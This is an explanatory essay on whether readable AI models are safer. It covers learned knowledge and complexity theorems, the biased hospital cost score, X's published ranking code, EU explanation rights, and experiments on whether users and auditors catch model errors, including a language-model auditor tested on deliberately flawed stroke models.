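Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Cole Wyeth's essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025). He was puzzled by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who had criticised modern AI as inscrutable and seemed to have a more readable alternative in mind. Byrnes asked whether the source code of such an alternative, if it were as knowledgeable as a person, would contain the fact that tyres are usually black.

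If the source code contains facts about tyres, it must also contain millions of other facts, which makes it too complicated to follow. (Engineers on the Cyc project have been writing down common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984, and learned systems overtook it long ago.) If it doesn't, the code must describe a way of learning, and the system will learn about tyres on its own. That code could be short and clear, but so was the code behind GPT-3, a 2020 language model that Yudkowsky considered inscrutable. Either way, there is no short, clear text that contains what the system knows.

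Similarly, a driving network has to distinguish a plastic bag blowing across the road from a rock of the same size, and its training code would be identical whether or not it had learned the difference.

The question matters less for small tasks. A list that predicts rearrest needs only a few facts about the world, which fit in three lines. Byrnes's dilemma applies to tasks that require a lot of knowledge, such as driving or judging what people mean by their posts.

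### A theorem about predictors

Wyeth thinks that a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would become extremely complicated as it learned. One of the reasons Wyeth gives is a theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved in 2006 in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

Legg's predictors read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

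K(p) ≥ n − c

where c is a constant that depends on neither p nor n.

The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one it predicts, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each prediction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is 1,000 bits long and the flipping takes another 50, the predictor fails on a sequence of complexity 1,050 or less. To predict every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, a predictor must itself be about a million bits long, however much data and computing time it has.

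Wyeth applies this to language models. The code that trains them is fairly simple, but a finished model can pick up a huge variety of patterns from whatever text a user gives it, so the finished model must be complex. It is easy to work out where the complexity comes from. The code, the data and the random numbers used in training together determine the model, so

K(model) ≤ K(code) + K(data) + K(random numbers) + c

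The code is short, and the random numbers usually come from a short program too. If the model is complex, most of its complexity must have come from the data, and someone who reads only the code will miss it.

This is good support for the claim that learned content must be long, but not that it must be unreadable. A telephone directory is very complex in Legg's sense, because no short program could generate it, but anyone can look up a number in it. The theorem also concerns predictors that can handle every sequence up to some level of complexity, including sequences constructed to defeat them. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some enormously complex sequences. If a million random digits are followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses zero will be right about every digit after the first million. A car doesn't have to predict everything, and nobody knows how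 complex a predictor of ordinary traffic needs to be. Wyeth describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", which seems fair.

### Could learned content stay readable?

One reply to Byrnes is that a system could learn for itself and still store what it learned in an orderly way. The learning algorithm might produce separate concepts in a known format, with an entry for tyres that includes their usual colour. There could be a billion entries, too many for anyone to read, but an auditor could look up the important ones. A commenter on Wyeth's essay proposes a related kind of program, which engineers could blend and adjust much as training adjusts a network's weights, but which would keep a compact structure that people can inspect.

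Additive models already do this on a small scale, since training determines the curves but every curve has a labelled axis. Waymo's driving system partly does it by using explicit objects and road layouts. It's unclear how much further this can go. An entry recording that tyres are black is useful only to a system that can identify a tyre in an image, and so far the systems that do this well are neural networks. The same commenter concedes that a transparent structure doesn't guarantee transparent behaviour, because even very simple systems can behave in complicated ways.

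Another reply is that auditors need to read only what the system is trying to achieve and how it chooses actions, not everything it knows. This has the same problem as readable limits around a learned core, because a car with an explicit goal of not hitting pedestrians still depends on the unreadable part to detect them. Wyeth also doubts that a simple algorithm makes its goals easy to identify. A language model's training objective is explicit in the code (predict the next word), but knowing it doesn't establish what the trained network is pursuing internally.

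A third group borrows an idea from computer security. Programmers who need provably secure software use only constructions that make proofs easy, rather than writing an arbitrary program and trying to prove it safe afterwards. Researchers might likewise find training methods that produce only models people can analyse. This would escape Byrnes's dilemma, since the content would be both learned and open to inspection, but nobody has yet found such a method whose models match ordinary networks at vision or language.

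### A readable search with an unreadable judgement

Some systems combine steps that people can follow with steps they can't. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Part of AlphaGo is a search through possible moves and replies, which anyone who knows the rules can follow as a series of board positions. The other part is a neural network that learned from a huge number of earlier games to estimate how promising each position is. An engineer could print out every line of play the program considered, but its choice among them depended mostly on the network's estimates.

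Kulveit adds that a programmer could easily modify AlphaGo to pick out a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate and present them as its reasons. A Go player might find them convincing and still learn almost nothing about why the network rated the position highly. Kulveit mainly meant this as an analogy for human experts, who may make up arguments for a sound intuition when pressed for reasons.

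An auditor can still use the readable half to check whether the program considered only legal moves and chose the one with the highest estimate. An auditor who doubts an estimate can play the position out. The same would be true of a car that generates several possible paths and takes the one a network scores highest. An auditor could confirm from the log that the car had considered stopping and that stopping got a lower score, but could not tell from the log why the network scored it lower.

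### A sensible rule with the wrong target

A reader can also understand a rule completely and still miss what is wrong with it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and left out race.

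The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

The fault was in the label the developer had trained the model to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year, used as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, and the gap was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The score forecast costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

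It makes no difference here whether the real formula was simple enough to read. Suppose it had been

predicted cost = $2,000 + $3,000 (if diabetic) + 0.5 × last year's cost

and consider two diabetic patients who are equally ill. One received $8,000 of care last year and the other, who lives far from a clinic, received $6,200. Their scores are $9,000 and $8,100. Race appears nowhere in this invented formula, every term is reasonable, and it might forecast costs very well. In the asthma case, doctors noticed a graph that contradicted what they knew about the disease, but nothing in this formula contradicts medical knowledge.

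An alert reader might question whether cost is a good measure of need, but couldn't tell from the formula. The insurance claims behind it would help only partly, because people who see doctors less often also receive fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues had to link the scores to blood tests and blood pressure readings in the hospital's own records. An auditor may therefore need data that the developer never used.

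The researchers estimated the effect of correcting the fault in two ways. In a simulation, they repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, so a real forecast would be unlikely to achieve as much. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label the models predicted. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions.

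Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores.

### What X has published

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed more of its ranking code than any other large platform, but what outsiders can learn from a release depends on which parts the company includes. Twitter published the code for its recommendation system on March 31, 2023. According to Arvind Narayanan's review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the release included the code that trains Twitter's models, but not the trained models or the data, which contain private information about users. Twitter also withheld the training code for most of the classifiers that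 detect rule-breaking posts, fearing that people would use it to evade them. Outsiders therefore could not run the system to find out why it had recommended a particular post. Sol Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release "highly redacted" but saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

Narayanan thought the most important disclosure was a formula, which Twitter had to publish separately because it wasn't in the code:

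score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P("not interested") + …

Each P is a model's estimate of the chance that this user will respond to this post in that way, and each w is a point value the company sets. The system places higher-scoring posts higher in the feed. Like AlphaGo, it uses a calculation that is easy to follow, but nobody can follow how the model arrives at the estimates that go into it.

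The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warns against concluding that these posts reached two to four times as many people. A higher score changes who sees a post, and their reactions change later scores, so the overall effect could be larger or smaller. Twitter could have measured this effect with an experiment, but a reader can't work it out from the code.

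In some ways the next major release, in January 2026, was less informative. X had by then handed the ranking to a single large network. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the company withheld the points "for security reasons", although in 2023 it had revealed, for example, that a reply which the author answered was worth 75 retweets. It also published no information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, complained that such releases give people the false impression that they could use them for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said that researchers had the code but not the model they would need to run it. (Lazzaroni also said that the 2023 version simply counted likes and replies. This overstates the change, since on Narayanan's account the earlier version already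 relied on predictions.)

In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Hamburg media researcher Gregor Wiedemann notes that earlier code referred explicitly to Elon Musk's posts and to Republican and Democratic ones, which readers could find and criticise. In the new design, any such preference would be inside the trained model. Wiedemann also argues that the model has learned to favour populist and right-wing content because anger keeps people on the platform. That is plausible, but by Wiedemann's own reasoning nobody can confirm it from the code.

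Experiments are a better way to find out. A study of nearly 5,000 X users, summarised in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), suggests that turning on the algorithmic feed can make people's political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after users went back to a chronological feed. Researchers can run an experiment like this without seeing the company's code, but they can't tell from it which part of the system is responsible.

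In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. In August, X released a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The new release included the points and the systems that filter out problematic posts. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said that people could run some parts themselves, including the ranker. X also began letting regular users download a file showing whether it had put any labels on their account or posts in the past calendar month. These labels can reduce a post's reach, and users can't find out from published code whether their own posts have them.

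In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said it wants users to be able to check whether it is holding back their posts, whether it treats people fairly, and why a given post appears in their feed. Users can answer much of the first question from the file of labels. Fairness depends on how often the classifiers are wrong and about whom, which requires testing to find out.

The third question is hard to answer even with the points in hand. Peter Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on the published code, gives the values for early December 2026. A like was worth 0.708 points, a reply between people who follow each other 20, and "not interested" −55.72. Suppose the network gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested". Counting only these three responses, the score is

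0.071 + 0.200 − 0.111 = 0.16

If the network had estimated the chance of "not interested" at 0.5%, the score would have been −0.01, and the post would probably have dropped far down the feed. Although a reader can check the arithmetic, the formula doesn't show whether 0.2% or 0.5% was the better estimate.

Mick's notes also show how quickly a disclosure goes out of date. The penalty for "not interested" was −43.2 in August, and by December it had changed four times and grown by 29%. X had also added a rule that removes the points a post earns from replies if the post fishes for them. Mick could not tell whether the rule was in force because the public code did not include its final switch. A reviewer with inside access could find out in minutes by looking at the running system.

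### A right to the "logic involved"

Under Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant the formula, a general description or something in between.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a customer rejected after an automated credit assessment was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the assessment (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment rated her too great a risk. A detailed description of every step would not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, which she could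 not be expected to understand. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling covers the fitted rule and the live inputs as they affect one person. A company can give the explanation the court suggests even for a black box, by changing an input, rerunning the model and reporting what happens. This explanation is also more dependable than a SHAP score because it describes an actual result. But a model with many inputs allows many such explanations, and a company could pick the least embarrassing one.

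The right also has little to do with what the system learned from. If the hospital score had fallen under the same law, a patient might have learned that she would have qualified if her care had cost $2,000 more the year before. That answer would have been strange enough to make some people suspicious, but it would not have told her that Black patients in general had to be sicker to qualify, which only appears when somebody compares thousands of patients.

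### What published training data can and cannot show

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, asks them to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. A newspaper can use this to find out whether a developer probably copied its website. But the summary would not help someone find out what the model learned about a disease or an ethnic group, because it doesn't include the individual examples or their labels. The requirement would not normally cover a network built only for driving or for detecting hate speech.

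A full release would be far more informative. Narayanan says that data matters much more than code in recommendation systems, because two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will generally behave more alike than two trained with the same algorithm on different data. With the full release, readers could check the data for missing groups and careless labels, though people who label posts often disagree about the right answer.

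They still could not tell which examples had caused a particular decision. Training adjusts the same weights again and again in response to every example, and it keeps no record of which example was responsible for what. The natural definition of one example's influence is a difference between two models:

influence of example i = output after training on everything − output after training on everything except i

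Measuring this means training the model again for each example. At one hour per training run, a million posts would take 114 years on one machine. Some shortcuts estimate the answer without retraining, but they rely on approximations that can fail badly for large networks.

Even an exact measure of each training example's influence can mislead. Suppose a classifier removes a post because the training data contained two nearly identical posts labelled as hate speech. Both have an influence of zero, because taking out either one leaves the other in place, even though taking out both would reverse the decision. To catch cases like this, an auditor would have to test pairs, and a million posts make about 500 billion pairs. Many decisions may have no small set of responsible examples, because thousands of posts each contributed a little. Some simpler methods avoid the problem. If a model classifies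 each new case by looking up the five most similar old ones, an auditor can always see which five it used.

Publishing data also poses a serious risk to privacy. The records behind a feed include what people read, whom they blocked and which posts they lingered on. Deleting the names doesn't make these records safe, because a few likes with their times may be enough to identify someone. Footage from cars includes faces, number plates and the houses where people park. Trained models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a company that publishes a network's weights may also be publishing some of that data.

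De Laat considers this objection along with three others: that people will game a published system, that competitors will copy it, and that most readers wouldn't understand it. De Laat starts by presuming in favour of complete openness but ends by recommending it only for oversight bodies, at least for now. The AI Act similarly lets authorities obtain the training data of systems it classes as high-risk. The public then has to trust that the authority looks carefully and has people who know what to look for.

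But an examiner can publish what private records show without publishing the records themselves. Obermeyer and colleagues got access to patients' files by working with the hospital, and the averages they published were enough for anyone to see that the score was faulty.

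## Do people catch the errors of a model they can read?

Some faults are visible in the rule itself, as the asthma term was in the pneumonia model. Whether readability makes a system safer then depends on whether readers notice such faults. Doctors noticed the asthma term, but people seldom publish the errors they missed, so reported successes are weak evidence of how often readers catch errors. Experiments are better evidence because the researchers know where the errors are and can count how many people find them.

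### Pricing flats with a clear model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The four groups differed in whether they saw these numbers or only the prediction, and in whether the formula used two inputs or eight. The researchers chose the formulas so that all groups saw the same prediction for almost every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

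In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two flats, with one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms, were meant to test whether people would catch the model's errors. The model priced the three-bathroom flat $700,000 higher than it would have priced the same flat with one bathroom, although few buyers would pay that much extra.

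People who saw the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did, although the researchers had expected them to. Following it more closely would have helped, because people who adjusted its predictions usually made them worse. On the three-bathroom flat, people with a clear model stayed nearer to the inflated price than people with a black box did. The two-bathroom flat had a real sale price, and a fifth group, which had no model, estimated it best.

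The later experiments varied the conditions:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Who corrected the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Clear groups |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, close to the US median | Clear groups |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | No guessing what the model would predict | Clear group |
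| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message in red pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

The participants were laypeople paid $1 to $2.50 for a short task, and the result concerns one kind of mistake in one simple model. Still, a two-term formula is about as readable as a model can be, and reading it did not help people catch its largest error.

### Why a clear display can hide a mistake

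Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mainly blame too much information, since people busy with the coefficients may not have noticed that the flat was odd. Experiment 4 supports this, because the gap disappeared when a warning drew everyone's attention to the layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear eight-input model, and so had the most to read, did worst at predicting the model's output and at pricing ordinary flats.

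Another possible cause is anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one already has in mind. People who understood the formula guessed correctly that it would give a high price, and they had that number in mind when they made their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low. But experiment 4 did not ask people to guess the model's price and the gap remained, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

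The evidence that people trusted the clear model too much is weaker. In experiment 1 they reported slightly more confidence in it (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but they did not act on that extra confidence, and the difference did not reappear in experiment 2.

Lacking an independent view of the answer probably matters more. When people in experiment 3 had already priced each flat themselves, the clear groups did no worse. Professionals also struggle when they see a suggestion before forming their own view. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to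 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test readability, but it suggests how strong an influence an explanation has to overcome when the answer is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as an output gets harder to check independently.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. In a randomised study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant saw some predictions from a normal model and some from one the researchers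 had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about two points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A useful effect is still possible, but recovery of the full 11.3 points falls outside this interval.

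Some of the explanations all but revealed the bias. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A highlighted rib could mean that the model is relying on the wrong feature, or that something near the rib deserves attention.

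Other studies of image explanations have also found little effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

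Some results are more positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. It also found that people relied too much on a system when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast bicycle demand, and those who could see a transparent model's curves had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who could not. This 6% difference was not significant either.

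*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports the most favourable recent result. People marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, and they scored 18% higher on average with transparent help than with black-box help, on a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms. The advantage was about 30% when the help came later, as a quality check. This larger advantage fits the experiments on pricing flats, because people checking existing work have an answer to compare with the model's. The benefit of transparency was not significant on a cruder measure, the total number of arousals.

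### Users and auditors

Nearly all these people were users rather than auditors. A user has one case, little time and a prediction already on the screen, while an auditor can spend days on the whole model, try it on invented cases and look up what other experts know. *MDEF-AI* draws a related distinction between understanding a model and understanding one prediction, and notes that clinicians mainly need to understand the prediction. A content moderator working through a queue is also a user. A driverless car has no user to read the model before it acts, so any benefit from the model's readability has to come through auditors.

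Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw at once from their model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test flats to trigger that error. Participants who were shown the same coefficients were no better at catching it.

Auditors also miss errors. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and one of two tools for examining it. Six people had an additive model with its curves, and five had SHAP charts of a black box. The researchers had built in six problems, and participants found 2.5 of them on average. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four people noticed. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it...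 makes sense." One of the 11 spotted that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names.

This is better evidence of undue trust than the flat-pricing experiments. Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular or because the charts looked transparent. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts that the researchers had relabeled so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others did, but rated it about as ready for use.

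Some of the survey's other results favour readable models. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP, and were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. People with more machine learning experience were more accurate and less willing to deploy the model. But the survey took about 44 minutes on average, so even these auditors had limited time.

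The results look better when reviewers have more time and work with a doctor. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an additive model that predicted sepsis from the records of 26,564 children. A team that included a physician found odd dips in the model's curve for body temperature and edited that part of the curve so that predicted risk only rose with temperature. Nobody had planted these errors, though, so we can't know how many others the team missed.

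An auditor can also misread a strange curve, either by dismissing a real pattern or by believing one that comes from the fitting method. *Interpretable Machine Learning* mentions a jump in mortality at around retirement age that researchers found in a readable model and that smoothing could have erased. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), three additive models of the COMPAS data were about equally accurate but showed very different patterns in who gets rearrested. An auditor who read only one of them, however carefully, would not see that the others differed from it.

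### Two hundred rules or a hundred thousand

Size affects users and auditors differently. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the answers of small models by hand and then say whether a slight change to the input would alter the answer. Among the 930 who passed a basic check, 64% got both questions right for decision trees, 46% for logistic regression and 36% for tiny neural networks, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the trees fell as the number of steps grew, and people could not reliably work through the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but used five because pilot participants took so long.

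A user only needs to follow the steps for one case. A balanced decision tree with 100,000 possible endings needs only about 17 yes-or-no questions per case, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072, so a patient could follow their own path in a few minutes. An auditor who wanted to know everything the tree does would have to read all 100,000 endings. At ten seconds each, that would take 278 hours, or about seven working weeks, compared with about half an hour for a model with 200 rules.

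Reading each rule once is not enough, because rules interact. In a list, a rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule has caught. The number of pairs among n rules is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 19,900 for 200 rules and about five billion for 100,000. No one could check five billion pairs by eye, so the larger list is readable only in the sense that any given line of it is.

In 2013, MIRI asked whether rules stay more transparent than a statistical network at a large scale. The answer depends partly on the model's size and partly on the tools for searching it. MIRI's essay pointed out that an engineer can at least query a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) about a particular subject, which may not be possible with a huge set of logical rules. It also cautioned that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes is no easier to read than a neural network if the nodes don't match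 concepts that people use.

An auditor with good tools could list every one of the 100,000 rules that mentions asthma, or have a program find all the cases where a higher fever lowers the predicted risk. Such tools make large models much more manageable, but they work best for errors that somebody has thought to look for. Researchers are also trying out language models as auditors, for example in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026).

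### How supporters of readable models reply

Rudin and her allies could fairly object that Jabbour's study did not test interpretable models. Its highlighted X-rays were post-hoc explanations of a black box, which Rudin rejects for much the same reason. This objection does not apply to the flat-pricing experiments, where people saw the actual formula.

They can also cite a study of their own, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), whose team includes Rudin. The team built a network that classifies recordings of brain activity by comparing them with stored examples. Eight medical professionals, none of them specialists in these recordings, classified 100 samples with and without its help. With it, their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. They also took longer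 over each sample, 32 seconds instead of 25, which may mean that they were studying the examples. However, no group used a black box, so the improvement could have come from the accurate predictions alone. The rise in average accuracy also doesn't show how often people rejected the network's mistakes.

Their best reply is that auditors should catch errors before anyone uses the model. A doctor with ten minutes per patient doesn't need to find the asthma problem if someone has already removed it. Repairs can also be made with little loss of accuracy. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a method that starts with the curve an expert would prefer for a variable such as blood pressure, then looks for a model with a similar curve among the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In some of its examples, the other curves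 barely changed.

This reply is persuasive where an organisation employs such auditors and gives them time, but accepting it means giving up the idea that readability protects people case by case. It also suggests that users and auditors should see different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that users give their own estimate first, get a warning when a case is unusual, and see the model's internals only if they ask for them. A hospital could do all this and still show an auditor every curve in the model.

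## How much can an auditor learn about a model nobody can read?

A neural network has no labelled curves for an auditor to read, but the auditor can still run it on chosen inputs and study the outputs. How much the auditor can learn this way depends on what they are looking for and whether the developer is honest.

### Planted flaws in stroke models

Liu and Yang tested whether a language model could audit prediction models through queries alone. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 facts about each of 19,435 patients, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a set of boosted trees and a neural network to predict death within six months, and another four models to predict death or dependency at six months. Then they made three copies of each of the eight models and planted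 one flaw in each copy, which gave them 24 flawed models and eight clean ones.

Eight of the flawed models underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as patients over a certain age with a particular symptom. Another eight lowered the predicted risk when an established danger sign was present. In the other eight, the predicted risk jumped or dropped suddenly at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke. The subgroup errors and sudden changes were large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27% or 73%.

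The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could write short programs that sent invented patient records to a model and collected the predictions, but it could not see the model's weights or any real patient's records. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It audited every model three times, typically taking 16 minutes. A program then marked its reports by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They compared Astra with a conventional audit script they had written for the purpose.

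| | GPT-6 Astra | Purpose-written script |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models in which it found the flaw | 23 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Problems reported that a program could check | 1,089 | 45 |
| Reports that failed the check | 655 (60%) | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed danger signs. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits amount to 24 independent cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

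Most of the reports that failed the check described something real but minor. In 412 of them, the model contained the feature at half the reported size or more, but below the threshold Liu and Yang had set. Nearly all of these features were small steps in the predictions of the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines. Another 79 reports were true for some patients but not on average. Liu and Yang could not find the features described in the remaining 164, which make up 15% of the checkable reports. They devised this breakdown after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the 60% figure.

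The explainable boosting machines received the most complaints, at 22.5 per audit, compared with 4.1 for the neural networks and 1.5 for the logistic regressions. Their curves are readable but consist of many small steps, so an auditor that lists every step will report many complaints.

When GPT-6 Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, and in 11 of those audits the first problem listed was not in the model. A reader who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't assume the top item is real. Each reported problem is a claim about the model's outputs, so a program can check it with more queries before anyone acts on it.

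The script's perfect score shows how much easier an audit is when the auditor knows what to look for. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but it was also told to look for exactly those three kinds of flaw. The study therefore doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have found a fourth kind. For example, ignoring blood pressure in patients who had not had a brain scan would not fit neatly into any of the three.

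The flaws were also common, as each faulty subgroup contained between 6% and 13% of the patients in the training data. With 10,000 random queries, an auditor would have only about a 10% chance of hitting a flaw that affected one input in 100,000 (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). A clever auditor would do better than random, but searching the millions of pixel values in a camera image is much harder than searching 25 medical facts, most of them yes-or-no.

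Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to write a formula describing each model. On average, its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, slightly more than an analyst's formulas did, but they typically had 128 terms. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks barely improved its formulas, from 94.7% to 95.1% of the variation. Such formulas are still post-hoc explanations, with the weaknesses that Rudin describes.

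An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model learned, so the relationships it describes may not hold among patients. GPT-6 Astra identified 601 relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge would not predict. Only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs.

### Measuring one number with few queries

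An auditor often wants a single number, such as how much worse a hate-speech classifier works on comments about one group than on comments about another. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Audit Me If You Can* that choosing queries well can greatly reduce the number needed to estimate this gap. Their method trains two stand-in models that both roughly match every answer received so far. One makes the gap between the groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The auditor then queries the comments on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the largest and smallest possible gaps are close together.

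In one test, the audited classifier had been deliberately biased against marginalised groups, and the gap between groups was measured as a difference in AUC. The proposed method needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling with fixed shares from each group needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. The 5,956 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652, so the real saving could be closer to ninefold. In another test, on a commercial language model that guessed people's professions from their biographies, the proposed method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748, but the advantage nearly vanished when the auditor could accept an error of 0.05.

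These savings matter to outside auditors, who may pay for each query or face a limit on how many they can send. But the researchers had about 50,000 labelled texts to choose from in each test, and an auditor without such a collection would have to build one first.

### What it means to pass

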